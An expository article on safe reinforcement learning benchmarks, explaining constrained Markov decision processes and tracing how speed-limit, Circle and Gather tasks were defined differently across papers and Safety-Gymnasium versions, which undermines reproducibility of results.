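# Safety benchmark tasks without a standard definition, and how they undermine reproducibility

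## What a safe reinforcement learning task has to specify

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error while keeping a separate measure of harm within bounds. Researchers compare training methods on simulated tasks, such as making a robot run as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit. For years, many of these tasks had names but no agreed definition. Each research group rebuilt "HalfCheetah with a speed limit" or "Ant-Circle", chose its own numbers where earlier papers gave none, and published results under the familiar name. When the results in two such papers conflict about which method is better, the difference may come from the methods or from the tasks.

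### Reward, cost and limit

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to increase the total reward. An episode is the sequence of steps from a start to the next reset. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action.

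Nothing in that model stops an agent from earning reward in harmful ways. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that could damage itself or hurt people nearby while it learns to assemble a product. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something harmful happens. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues against this remedy. A penalty that is too small leaves the agent unsafe, one that is too large may keep it from learning anything, and a designer can't work out the right size from a safety requirement before training starts.

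They proposed to standardise instead on the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which keeps reward and harm apart. It adds a cost function, which assigns a cost to each time step, and a cost limit. In the form Ray and colleagues used for their experiments, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

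Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\tau$ is a trajectory, the record of one episode under that policy. The index $t$ counts time steps up to the last one, $T$. At step $t$ the agent receives reward $r_t$ and incurs cost $c_t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all episodes the policy could produce, and $d$ is the cost limit. The problem is to find the policy with the highest average total reward among those whose average total cost is at most $d$.

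Ray and colleagues set the cost to 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and limit the average cost to $d = 25$ per episode of 1,000 steps. A policy may therefore take unsafe steps 2.5% of the time. The limit applies only to the average, so a policy with no unsafe steps in half of its episodes and 50 in each of the others meets it exactly.

Achiam and colleagues had written the constraint differently, with an endless sum and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

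$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \gamma^3 c_3 + \cdots\right] \le d$$

The left side is the expected discounted total cost under policy $\pi$, and the cost of each step can depend on the state, the action and the next state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost incurred 100 steps into the episode is multiplied by about 0.37. The letter $d$ is used for the limit on both the discounted and the undiscounted total, but a limit of 25 is a different constraint in each case.

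Five algorithms recur in the published comparisons.

- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) raises reward through many small policy changes and ignores cost altogether, so researchers use it as an unconstrained yardstick.
- PPO-Lagrangian subtracts cost from PPO's objective with a weight, the Lagrange multiplier, that grows while average cost exceeds $d$ and shrinks while average cost is below it.
- TRPO-Lagrangian applies the same adjustable weight to Trust Region Policy Optimization, a method that caps how far one update may move the policy.
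- CPO, the method of Achiam and colleagues, searches at each update for the change that gains the most reward while estimated cost stays within $d$ and the new policy stays close to the old one.
- FOCOPS, from Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, first works out the best such change without regard to what the agent's neural network can represent, then fits the network to it with simple gradient steps.

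All of these except PPO take $d$ as an input. FOCOPS also has an adjustable cost weight, which Zhang and colleagues changed at each update by 0.01 times the gap between the measured cost and the limit $d$. With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 35 would raise the weight by 0.1. Changing $d$ therefore affects how the agent is trained as well as whether it is judged safe at the end.

### The robots and the simulator

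Most of these tasks use a few simulated robots that run in MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. The robots come with Gymnasium, a library of reinforcement learning environments that the Farama Foundation maintains as the successor to OpenAI Gym. The most common robot is HalfCheetah, a flat, two-legged runner with nine body parts, described in Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*. The agent applies torque to six joints, 20 times per simulated second, to make it run forward. MOSAIC's *MuJoCo*, a page of third-party documentation, briefly describes the others: Hopper is a single hopping leg, Walker2d a pair of legs that walks in a plane, Ant a four-legged robot, Swimmer a three-link snake in fluid, and Humanoid a full human figure with 17 joints.

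None of these robots was built for safety research. The official HalfCheetah definition specifies the body, the observations, the reward and the episode length. It has no cost function, speed limit or cost limit, so anyone who wants a safety task has to add all three.

### The fields of a complete specification

A task specification is everything that two groups must hold fixed to run the same task and score it the same way. It includes details of the environment (the simulated world and the signals it returns), the algorithm, and the scoring of the trained policy. The examples below draw partly on *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a safe reinforcement learning benchmark that runs on graphics processors.

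| Field | Belongs to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robot model and simulator version | Environment | HalfCheetah-v5 needs MuJoCo 2.3.3 or later |
| Observations | Environment | 17 numbers for HalfCheetah by default |
| Reward | Environment | HalfCheetah: forward speed minus 0.1 times the squared size of the action |
| Cost function | Environment | 1 for each step above the speed threshold, otherwise 0 |
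| Speed threshold or boundary | Environment | 3.21 m/s for HalfCheetah at the easiest level in Tomilin and colleagues |
| Cost limit $d$ | Algorithm and scoring | 25 in Ray and colleagues |
| Episode length | Environment | 1,000 steps by default for HalfCheetah |
| Early termination | Environment | HalfCheetah never ends early; Hopper does when it falls |
| Discounting of cost | Algorithm, and scoring if the reported totals use it | $\gamma = 0.99$ in the speed-limit tasks of Zhang and colleagues |
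| Training budget | Scoring | 10 million steps for the simpler robots in Ray and colleagues; 500 million in Tomilin and colleagues |
| Rule for calling a result safe | Scoring | Average episode cost below 25 in Tomilin and colleagues |

Several of these assignments are less clear-cut than they look in a table, especially that of the cost limit. Mathematically, the limit $d$ is part of the problem, so a CMDP with a limit of 50 is a different CMDP from one with a limit of 25. In software, the limit is usually set outside the environment. Ray and colleagues' task suite, Safety Gym, returns a cost at every step but deliberately leaves the limit to the human designer and the form of the constraint to the algorithm. Two groups can therefore install identical environment code and still solve different problems.

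In principle, the environment should define the cost function, but the speed-limit tasks long had no official one. The function can take quite different forms, and a cost limit has no meaning until the function is known. Suppose HalfCheetah runs at 3.5 m/s where the speed threshold is 3.21. A binary cost for that step is 1. A hinge cost, which counts only the excess speed, is 0.29. Zhang and colleagues used the speed itself as the cost, which gives 3.5. With an undiscounted limit of 25 per episode, the robot could take 25 such steps under the binary cost, 86 under the hinge cost and 7 if speed is the cost. In the last case, slow steps also count toward the limit, since any movement has a cost.

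A task has to specify its observations because they determine what the agent can learn from. The documentation for EnvPool, a library that reimplements the Gymnasium robots, lists 111 observed numbers for the older Ant-v3 and 27 for Ant-v4. If a paper gives the task only as "Ant", readers can't tell which set of observations the agent received.

The rule for calling a result safe can differ between a paper's theory and its experiments. Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint on discounted cost and require it to hold from every possible starting state. In their experiments, they check whether the final policy's undiscounted cost, averaged over 128 evaluation episodes, stays below 25, which is a looser condition and easier to measure. This is a sensible way to run a benchmark, but someone who rebuilt the task from the formal definition alone would score it differently.

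### Two meanings of "threshold"

The vocabulary makes this worse. A speed-limit task with a binary cost has two cut-offs, the speed above which a single step incurs cost and the total cost a policy is allowed to incur over an episode. Many papers call the second a "cost threshold", including *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym.

Tomilin and colleagues use "cost threshold" for two different quantities in the appendix where they check their Ant speed task against the one in Safety-Gymnasium. The first is a speed, 2.62 metres per second. The second, a few lines later, is the limit of 25 on total cost per episode that they use in training. They keep the two apart elsewhere in the paper, so this is a slip of wording, not a flaw in the experiment.

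The slip would still mislead anyone who rebuilt the task from that passage. With 2.62 as the episode budget, the robot could exceed its speed threshold on only two steps in an average episode of 1,000 steps. With 25 as the speed threshold, the constraint would never matter, because 2.62 m/s is already about as fast as the unconstrained Ant runs in that benchmark. Zhang and colleagues use "cost threshold" for a limit on accumulated speed, which is 103.12 for Ant, and their task has no per-step speed threshold. Separate names avoid the confusion. The speed threshold is the speed above which a step incurs cost, and the cost limit is $d$.

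### Tasks without a standard definition

A task lacks a standard definition when researchers use the same name for it but don't all follow a single document or code release that specifies every field in the table. Ray and colleagues wrote in 2019 that safe exploration research had no standard set of environments, and that papers used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made methods hard to compare.

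Incomplete definitions tend to lead to specification drift. For example, one group publishes a named task with a reward and a cost function, but doesn't specify whether cost totals are discounted. Another group rebuilds the task in a newer simulator and uses its own default. A later group copies that version and adjusts the cost limit because the robot now runs faster. Each change is reasonable, but the resulting versions differ and still share a name.

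How much drift matters depends on what "reproducing" a result means. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that authors who distinguish "reproducibility" from "replicability" define the terms in contradictory ways, so it is safer to describe the activity than to rely on either term.

Rerunning the same code is the narrowest test of a result. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the NeurIPS conference's reproducibility programme, uses the word "reproducible" only for this case, where the data and tools are also the same. Drift in the task's definition doesn't affect this test, because the code includes every unstated choice.

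Rebuilding the task and the method from a paper is harder. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) calls this replicability, in which a different team writes its own code and looks for qualitatively similar results. That team has to guess the value of every field that the original paper omits.

Testing whether a finding holds on a similar task differs from reproducing it, because the researcher changes the task on purpose. If CPO beats PPO-Lagrangian at one speed threshold and loses at another, the researcher has learned something about the algorithms. When a task is undefined, a group trying to rebuild it can change it by accident, by filling a gap in the description with a different value. If the group's results then don't match the published ones, nobody can tell from the paper alone whether the task differed or the original finding doesn't hold.

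Even a careful rebuild of a task can leave a lot unspecified, as a comparison by Tomilin and colleagues suggests. They trained PPO-Lagrangian on the Ant speed task in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, with the same speed threshold, a cost limit of 25, episodes of 1,000 steps, 2 million training steps and ten seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one run). Both versions reached a reward near 3,000 with costs around the limit. But CRAX levelled off after about 1.0 million steps and Safety-Gymnasium after about 1.9 million, so stopping at 1 million steps would have made the two look quite different.

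The starting rewards also differed, at about −10 in CRAX and −175 in Safety-Gymnasium. The paper attributes this to how each setup handles actions. CRAX squeezes each action into the permitted range before computing the penalty for large actions, whereas the Safety-Gymnasium setup computes the penalty on the raw action and lets the simulator clip it afterwards. The contact physics and the two PPO implementations differed too, so the experiment does not show whether the task or the code caused the gap in learning speed. It also involved only one robot and one constrained algorithm, so it does not show whether a rebuild of this quality would preserve a ranking of algorithms.

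## How the same task name came to cover different tasks

Two groups of tasks recur in safe reinforcement learning papers, and their definitions diverged in different ways. The speed-limit tasks never had an original definition. Achiam and colleagues published one for Circle and Gather in 2017, with nearly all of its numbers. Later papers cited it as their source, but their tasks still differed from it.

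### Speed limits for HalfCheetah

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) designed one of the earlier versions, HalfCheetah-Safe, in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*. They used it to test training methods that aim to keep a policy safe at every update, not only at the end of training. The methods are based on Lyapunov functions, which control theorists use to prove that a system stays within bounds. In HalfCheetah-Safe, the robot earns reward for running, but each step at a speed above 1 incurs a cost of 1. The paper gives no unit for speed, though the standard MuJoCo robots report it in metres per second. Episodes last 200 steps, a fifth of HalfCheetah's default length, and the cost limit is 50, so the robot may exceed the speed threshold for a quarter of an episode.

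Even this fairly careful description leaves out some fields. The paper's formal problem discounts cost, but the appendix on the tasks gives no discount factor. The appendix also lists 18 observed numbers for HalfCheetah, one more than the standard robot has by default, and doesn't identify the extra one.

A year later, Zhang and colleagues tested FOCOPS by putting speed limits on six robots. Their cost is the robot's speed, which is $|v_x|$ for a robot that moves along a line and $\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2}$ for one that moves across a plane. They discount it at 0.99 over episodes of up to 1,000 steps. To set each limit, they trained PPO without any constraint for a million steps and halved its cost, which gave 151.99 for HalfCheetah.

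That number is easier to understand as a speed. The discount weights over a full episode add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{999} 0.99^t = \frac{1 - 0.99^{1000}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 100$$

so a robot that holds a constant speed $v$ has a discounted cost of about $100v$. HalfCheetah's episodes never end early, so the sum always has all 1,000 terms. The limit of 151.99 therefore corresponds to a steady 1.52 m/s.

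If the limit applied to the undiscounted total instead, it would allow an average speed of only 0.15 m/s. This is inconsistent with the published scores, in which FOCOPS earned a reward of about 1,612 at a reported cost of about 152. HalfCheetah's reward on any step can't exceed its forward speed, so its speeds must have added up to at least about 1,612 before discounting.

Ji and colleagues packaged another version in 2023 as part of Safety-Gymnasium. It assigns a cost of 1 to each step above 3.2096 m/s, a threshold that comes from a trained agent. Researchers usually run it with a cost limit of 25 over 1,000 steps. Ji and colleagues wrote in the project's README that safe reinforcement learning researchers used speed tasks widely, but that the tasks had "no official library" and researchers had to construct the cost from other information the simulator returned. In the README's comparison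 of existing task libraries, the row for velocity constraints has "N/A" where the other rows name a software engine.

| | Chow and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Safety-Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the task | HalfCheetah-Safe | HalfCheetah-v3 | SafetyHalfCheetahVelocity-v1 |
| Cost of one step | 1 if speed is above 1, otherwise 0 | The speed itself | 1 if speed is above 3.2096, otherwise 0 |
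| Episode length | 200 | Up to 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Discount factor for cost | Not given | 0.99 | Usually none in scoring |
| Cost limit | 50 | 151.99 | Usually 25 |
| Steady speed that just meets the limit | 1 m/s | 1.52 m/s | 3.21 m/s |

The names in the first row differ, but they don't help a reader much in telling the tasks apart. "HalfCheetah-v3" is the name of the ordinary robot in OpenAI Gym. When people discuss these tasks, they tend to call all of them "HalfCheetah with a speed limit".

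Suppose a robot runs at a constant 1.5 m/s. In HalfCheetah-Safe, it exceeds the speed threshold on all 200 steps and has a total cost of 200, four times the limit. (If Chow and colleagues discounted the cost at 0.99, the total would be about 87, still above the limit.) Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, its discounted cost is about 150, just inside the limit of 151.99. In Safety-Gymnasium, it has no cost. Depending on the definition, a paper could truthfully report the same run as a serious violation or as no violation.

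The definitions keep a fixed order from strict to lenient when a robot runs at a steady speed, but not in general. If a robot moves at 5 m/s on a quarter of its steps, spread evenly through the episode, and at exactly 1 m/s on the rest, its cost in HalfCheetah-Safe is 50, which meets the limit. Its average speed is 2 m/s, so its discounted cost under Zhang and colleagues' definition is about 200, well over the limit of 151.99. In Safety-Gymnasium it exceeds the speed threshold on 250 steps, ten times the usual limit. The robot therefore satisfies only the HalfCheetah-Safe definition, which is the strictest one for a steady runner. No real gait changes speed so abruptly, but the example shows why rescaling the limit isn't enough to translate results from one task to another. That would require the robot's speed at every step, which papers rarely publish.

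The definitions also differ in what speeds they treat as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues set their limit at half of unconstrained PPO's cost, so PPO must have had a discounted cost of about 304, equivalent to a steady 3.04 m/s. A robot that held that speed would never incur a cost in Safety-Gymnasium. The comparison is rough, because discounting puts most of the weight on the first few seconds, when the robot is still speeding up, so PPO's later speed was probably higher. Still, Zhang and colleagues' example of unconstrained running would be somewhere near the boundary of safe running in Safety-Gymnasium.

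All of these follow arithmetically from the definitions. They prove that the tasks are different problems, but not that the ranking of any two algorithms would reverse from one task to another.

### Circle

In the Circle task, an agent earns reward for running around a large circle, but it incurs a cost whenever it leaves a strip that is narrower than the circle. Achiam and colleagues defined the reward and cost of a step as

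$$R = \frac{x v_y - y v_x}{1 + \left|\sqrt{x^2+y^2} - r\right|}, \qquad C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |x| > x_{\text{lim}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $(x, y)$ is the agent's position, $(v_x, v_y)$ is its velocity and $r$ is the radius of the circle. The boundary $x_{\text{lim}}$ is the distance from the middle of the strip to either edge. The reward's numerator is large when the agent moves fast anticlockwise, and its denominator grows as the agent strays from the circle. No physical wall stops the agent at the boundary. With a radius of 10 and a boundary of 3, an agent that ignored cost and ran steadily around the circle would be outside the strip about 81% of the time.

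Chow and colleagues used the task alongside HalfCheetah-Safe, and Zhang and colleagues used it for FOCOPS. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), a different group with a different Zhang, also used it in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, P3O, is a version of PPO that adds a penalty to the training objective when the estimated cost exceeds the limit.

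| Paper | Robot | Radius | Boundary | Episode length | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues | Point mass | 15 | 2.5 | 50–65 | 5 |
| Achiam and colleagues | Ant | 10 | 3 | 500 | 10 |
| Achiam and colleagues | Humanoid | 10 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chow and colleagues | Point mass | 15 | 2.5 | 65 | 7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ant | 10 | 3 | Up to 1,000 | 50 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Humanoid | 10 | 2.5 | Up to 1,000 | 50 |
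| Zhang, Shen and colleagues | Ant | 10 | 3 | 1,000 | 50 |

The most obvious difference, the radius, comes from the choice of robot and isn't drift. Achiam and colleagues set it to 15 for the point mass, a simple robot that slides around the plane, and to 10 for Ant and Humanoid. Chow and colleagues used only the point mass, and Zhang and colleagues used only the other two, so both groups copied the right value. A reader of only the two later papers might wrongly conclude that one of them had changed the geometry.

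Humanoid-Circle shows the change in cost limit most clearly. Zhang and colleagues used the same radius, boundary, maximum episode length and discount factor (0.995) as Achiam and colleagues, but raised the limit from 10 to 50. They also raised it from 10 to 50 for Ant-Circle, where they doubled the episode length. Chow and colleagues raised the limit for the point mass from 5 to 7, and neither paper gives a reason for its change.

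Zhang and colleagues state that they used exactly the same geometry, reward and cost function as the original. This is accurate, but a reader could easily assume that the cost limit was the same too. The original paper makes this misunderstanding more likely because its appendix lists the radius and boundary under "Environments" but the cost limit under "Algorithm parameters", next to the batch size. Anyone who copied the environment from the first list would still have had to find the limit in the second or choose their own.

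The limit of 10 also applied to a different quantity in the original. Achiam and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 for the point mass and 20 for the other robots in Circle). They added this probability to the cost of each step, to leave a margin for the algorithm's approximation errors. To keep the combined total within the limit, a policy had to keep its real cost somewhat lower. The learning curves in their main comparison also show the combined total. Chow and colleagues mention this technique but object that it needs knowledge of the environment and complicates the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues define only the plain cost. The original limit was therefore tighter relative to the later ones than the table suggests.

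The robots changed as well. Achiam and colleagues ran their experiments in rllab, an older library of control tasks. Zhang and colleagues moved Circle to OpenAI Gym and dropped the point-mass version because Gym had no point mass. Both libraries have a Humanoid, but the one in the original experiments takes 10 action values at each step, while Gym's takes 17. For Ant, Achiam and colleagues list 32 observed values, and Zhang, Shen and colleagues list 113. These differences change the learning problem even when the circle is the same.

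#### A missing absolute value

The P3O paper prints a different cost function for the task. The original cost is 1 when $|x| > x_{\text{lim}}$, but Zhang, Shen and colleagues give the condition as $x > x_{\text{lim}}$. Taken literally, this removes the left edge of the strip, so the agent could run around the whole left half of the circle without any cost. An agent that ignored cost would be in the unsafe area about 40% of the time instead of 81%.

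This is probably a misprint. According to the next sentence, the agent may move only "in a narrow space", which describes a strip from −3 to 3 but not an area that extends left without end. Only the code that produced the results could confirm this, and until someone checks it, the missing bars shouldn't count as a real difference between the tasks. However, anyone who rebuilt the task from the printed formula would end up with a different task.

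#### Matching numbers and different scores

Apart from that formula, the two Zhang papers use the same radius, boundary, episode length and cost limit for Ant-Circle. Yet FOCOPS earned a reward of about 966 in the paper that introduced it and about 232 in the P3O comparison, after 10 million training steps in both.

Discounting could explain some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode discounts the cost before comparing it with the limit. With their discount factor of 0.995, a limit of 50 would allow about 250 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000, if the agent spread them evenly. Zhang, Shen and colleagues built on code by Ray and colleagues, whose constraint formula sums cost without discounting. If Zhang, Shen and colleagues scored cost that way, the same limit would allow only 50 unsafe steps. An agent that can be outside the strip for five times as many steps can follow the circle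 more closely and earn more reward.

This remains a guess, because the comparison is between papers that also differ in other ways. Zhang, Shen and colleagues wrote their own implementation of FOCOPS, used a discount factor of 0.99 and trained larger neural networks. The fourfold gap shows that matching the numbers papers usually print isn't enough to make scores comparable, but we can't tell which of the remaining differences caused it.

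### Gather

The definition of Gather changed more than that of Circle. The agent moves around an area with apples and bombs, earns reward for each apple, and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches. Zhang and colleagues left the task out of their FOCOPS experiments, but the other two groups adapted it.

| Paper | Robot | Apples and bombs | Reward per apple | Reward per bomb | Episode length | Cost limit |
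|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues | Point mass | 2 and 8 | +10 | 0 | 15 | 0.1 |
| Achiam and colleagues | Ant | 8 and 8 | +10 | 0 | 500 | 0.2 |
| Chow and colleagues | Point mass | 2 and 8 | +10 | −10 | 15 | 4 for DDPG, 2 for PPO |
| Chow and colleagues | Ant | 8 and 8 | +10 | −20 | Up to 500 | 10 for DDPG, 5 for PPO |
| Zhang, Shen and colleagues | Point mass | 8 and 8 | +1 | −1 | 100 | 0.5 |

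In the original Point-Gather, a limit of 0.1 allows the agent to collect an average of one bomb every ten episodes. With a limit of 4, it may collect half the bombs on the map in every episode. The original limit requires an agent that almost never makes a mistake, while a moderately careful agent can meet the looser one. An algorithm that does well on one of these tasks won't necessarily do well on the other.

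The reward also changed, though less visibly. Achiam and colleagues kept bombs out of the reward, so only the constraint gave the agent a reason to avoid them. Both later groups also subtract reward for each bomb. An agent that ignores the constraint therefore still learns to avoid some bombs, which partly undoes the separation of reward and harm that constrained problems are meant to provide. Zhang, Shen and colleagues themselves note that the deduction discourages even unconstrained PPO from collecting bombs, although PPO still breaks the limit. As a result, the gap between constrained and unconstrained algorithms may look smaller in their version than in the original.

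Rewards from the different versions aren't comparable either. An agent that collects every apple and no bombs earns 20 in the original Point-Gather and 8 in the P3O version. In the P3O paper, P3O earned 4.57, which would be a poor score out of 20 but a respectable one out of 8.

#### Different limits for different algorithms

Chow and colleagues used different cost limits for the same task within a single paper. They combined their methods with two standard algorithms, PPO and DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient). On Gather, the DDPG versions had twice the cost limit of the PPO versions.

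The limits may have differed so that each group of algorithms had one it could meet. Chow and colleagues found that the PPO versions controlled cost better and could meet lower limits, while the DDPG versions tended to learn faster. They attribute DDPG's difficulty in tightly controlling cost to its use of old data.

The different limits affect comparisons between the DDPG and PPO versions, but not comparisons within either group, since each group shared a limit. On Gather, a DDPG agent could collect twice as many bombs as a PPO agent and still count as safe, so part of any DDPG advantage in reward or learning speed could come from the looser constraint. Chow and colleagues also report that DDPG learned faster on HalfCheetah-Safe, where the appendix gives one limit for both groups, so their general conclusion doesn't depend on Gather alone. But a reader who saw only the learning curves labelled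 "Ant-Gather" could easily assume that both groups had solved the same problem.

The limit of 10 for DDPG on Ant-Gather also doesn't seem to fit the rest of the description. The cost is the number of bombs the agent collects, and each episode starts with eight. If bombs disappear when collected, the cost can never exceed 8 and the constraint has no effect. Yet Chow and colleagues report that unconstrained agents broke the limits in their tasks. Perhaps bombs reappeared, or the agent could touch the same bomb repeatedly, or the printed limit isn't the one they used. The description of Ant-Gather does contain at least one slip, because it says the task is the same as Point-Circle but with an ant, when it must mean Point-Gather. Anyone rebuilding the task from the paper would have to pick one of these explanations.

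### Why the definitions drifted

One ordinary cause of the drift is that conference papers have strict page limits, so authors use the main text for the algorithm and move the task's numbers to an appendix. The main text of Chow and colleagues' paper describes HalfCheetah-Safe in one sentence, with no speed threshold, episode length or cost limit, and gives the boundary of the Circle task only as the symbol $x_{\text{lim}}$. The values are in the third appendix.

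A summary in the main text can also suggest the wrong task. Zhang and colleagues write in theirs that they impose a speed limit, and that they calculated the "cost thresholds" from 50% of the speed that an unconstrained PPO agent reached. Their appendix explains that the cost is the speed itself and that the 50% applies to its discounted total. A reader who saw only the main text would probably build a task with a cost of 1 for each step above half of PPO's speed, which would be reasonable but closer to the Safety-Gymnasium task than to the one that Zhang and colleagues ran.

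Ageing software forces some changes to tasks, even when researchers have read all the earlier work. The original Circle and Gather tasks depended on rllab. Safety Gym, the 2019 suite by Ray and colleagues, depends on an old version of mujoco-py, a package that lets Python programs control the MuJoCo simulator. According to the Safety-Gymnasium README, that version dates from October 2019, and Safety Gym's own code last changed in November 2021. OpenAI Gym 0.26 then changed how training programs and environments exchange information, so code written for the older interface needed changes too. Ji and colleagues responded by redesigning Safety Gym for a current version of MuJoCo and fixed some bugs in the process.

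Porting a task this way is often the only way to keep it running, but it involves a series of small decisions. The new library may not have the same robot, as with the point mass in OpenAI Gym, or may give it a different body. Fixing a bug improves the environment, but it can also change the task, because agents trained on the old version may have learned to deal with the bug or even exploit it. Results from before and after the port then have the same label even though they come from slightly different tasks.

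Speed-limit tasks could also differ in the code that computed the cost, which each researcher had to write before Safety-Gymnasium. At every step, the simulator returned an observation, a reward and some extra values called `info`. For HalfCheetah, these extra values include the robot's speed but not a cost, so researchers wrote a wrapper, a short piece of code that sits between the simulator and the training algorithm, reads the speed and returns a cost.

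Such a wrapper may need only a line or two, which is probably why people didn't treat it as a benchmark that needed a name and a version number. But those lines define most of the safety task. Whoever writes them has to decide whether the cost is binary or proportional to speed, and whether to count running backward or, for a robot like Ant, moving sideways. Zhang and colleagues counted both. Another group could leave out either one and still correctly describe its task as Ant with a speed limit.

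The cost limit is even easier to change, because researchers have a good reason to adjust it. A limit is useful only if an agent that ignores it will exceed it. Achiam and colleagues checked this by training TRPO, an unconstrained algorithm, on each of their tasks. Zhang and colleagues guaranteed it for the speed tasks by setting the limit at half of PPO's cost. When the robot, the simulator or the episode length changes, the old limit may become impossible to meet or too loose to have any effect, so researchers should choose a new one. This causes problems for later readers when the new limit is reported without the old one, as happened with Circle.

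Packaging a task in a shared library removes the need for private wrappers. In Safety-Gymnasium, each step returns the cost separately from the reward, so two groups that install the same version get the same cost function. But earlier definitions still exist outside the library. Safety-Gymnasium has its own Circle tasks, with three difficulty levels and five robots, including an ant. Its README separately lists mujoco-circle, the name under which Zhang and colleagues had released their Circle code. A paper that reports results on "Ant-Circle" therefore has to name the library and level for readers to know which task was used.

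## Speed thresholds taken from a trained agent

Safety-Gymnasium gave the speed-limit tasks a shared cost function, but each robot still needed its own speed threshold. No outside standard sets a safe speed for a simulated cheetah, so Safety-Gymnasium took the thresholds from its own trained agent and later replaced all six.

### The half-speed rule

Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page for these tasks, *Safe Velocity*, defines the threshold as 50% of the maximum speed the agent reaches after PPO has converged, with a training budget of a million steps. For HalfCheetah, the current threshold of 3.2096 m/s implies a PPO maximum of about 6.42 m/s.

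A rule like this adapts to robots that move at very different speeds, and an agent that ignores cost will likely break the limit. But the rule isn't precise enough for another group to recompute the limits. "Maximum speed" could mean the fastest single step, the highest average over an episode, or the average of the best training run. These can differ a lot for a legged robot, which speeds up and slows down within each stride. The page also doesn't specify the PPO implementation, its settings or the number of seeds.

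The Safety-Gymnasium paper doesn't fill these gaps. Its appendix gives the threshold only as the symbol $v_{\text{limit}}$, with no values and no mention of PPO. The main text suggests a different task. It describes the cost as the Euclidean norm of the robot's velocity, which, taken literally, makes the cost the speed itself, as in the FOCOPS experiments. The appendix and the documentation both define a binary cost.

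The two parts of the rule also conflict, because PPO hasn't converged on HalfCheetah after a million steps. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a results page for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, lists an average PPO reward of 6,922 after 10 million steps. HalfCheetah's reward at each step can't exceed its forward speed, so the robot must have averaged at least 6.92 m/s over 1,000 steps. With ten times the training, PPO's average speed was higher than the maximum speed used to set the threshold. Applying the rule to that agent would have given HalfCheetah a threshold of at least 3.46 m/s.

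### What the threshold inherits from PPO

Two implementations of the PPO algorithm can produce agents of very different quality. OmniSafe compared its PPO implementation with the ones in two other open-source libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, on the six speed-limit tasks. The table lists the average rewards.

| Robot | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 | Highest divided by lowest |
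|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 | 6,299 | 5,075 | 1.8 |
| Ant | 4,296 | 2,607 | 1,781 | 2.4 |
| Hopper | 2,680 | 1,835 | 839 | 3.2 |
| Walker2d | 3,806 | 3,748 | 3,304 | 1.2 |
| Humanoid | 1,106 | 677 | 763 | 1.6 |
| Swimmer | 113 | 38 | 274 | 7.2 |

For HalfCheetah, these rewards correspond to average speeds of at least 3.5, 6.3 and 5.1 m/s. Thresholds set at half these speeds would be about 1.8, 3.1 and 2.5 m/s, so the choice of library alone could have moved the threshold by more than 1 m/s. These estimates are rough because the rule uses maximum speed and OmniSafe doesn't state the training budget for the comparison. No library is consistently the fastest, as Tianshou's PPO did best on HalfCheetah and worst on Swimmer.

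Results also varied widely within each library. The standard deviation of HalfCheetah's reward was between 1,564 and 2,225 in evaluations covering several seeds. That is about 1.6 to 2.2 m/s in average speed, or 0.8 to 1.1 m/s after halving. If the threshold was based on the maximum over several training runs, the number of runs would affect it too, because the fastest of ten is usually faster than the fastest of three.

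Two groups can still run the same task today because the library fixes the threshold. The dependence on PPO matters when someone wants to check the number, extend the rule to a new robot, or reapply it in a different simulator. It also limits what the number means, because "half of unconstrained speed" refers to the speed of one PPO agent that nobody else can identify.

### Two sets of thresholds

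Safety-Gymnasium lists an earlier set of thresholds, v0, under its version history. The current set is v1.

| Robot | v0 threshold (m/s) | v1 threshold (m/s) | v1 divided by v0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.04845 | 0.2282 | 4.71 |
| Hopper | 0.37315 | 0.7402 | 1.98 |
| Walker2d | 1.7075 | 2.3415 | 1.37 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.8795 | 3.2096 | 1.11 |
| Ant | 2.5745 | 2.6222 | 1.02 |
| Humanoid | 2.3475 | 1.4149 | 0.60 |

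The new speed threshold is almost five times the old one for Swimmer and twice the old one for Hopper, but 40% lower for Humanoid. Anyone copying the numbers by hand from the documentation could easily copy the wrong ones, because the task names in the table of old thresholds still end in "v1" and only the heading above identifies them as v0.

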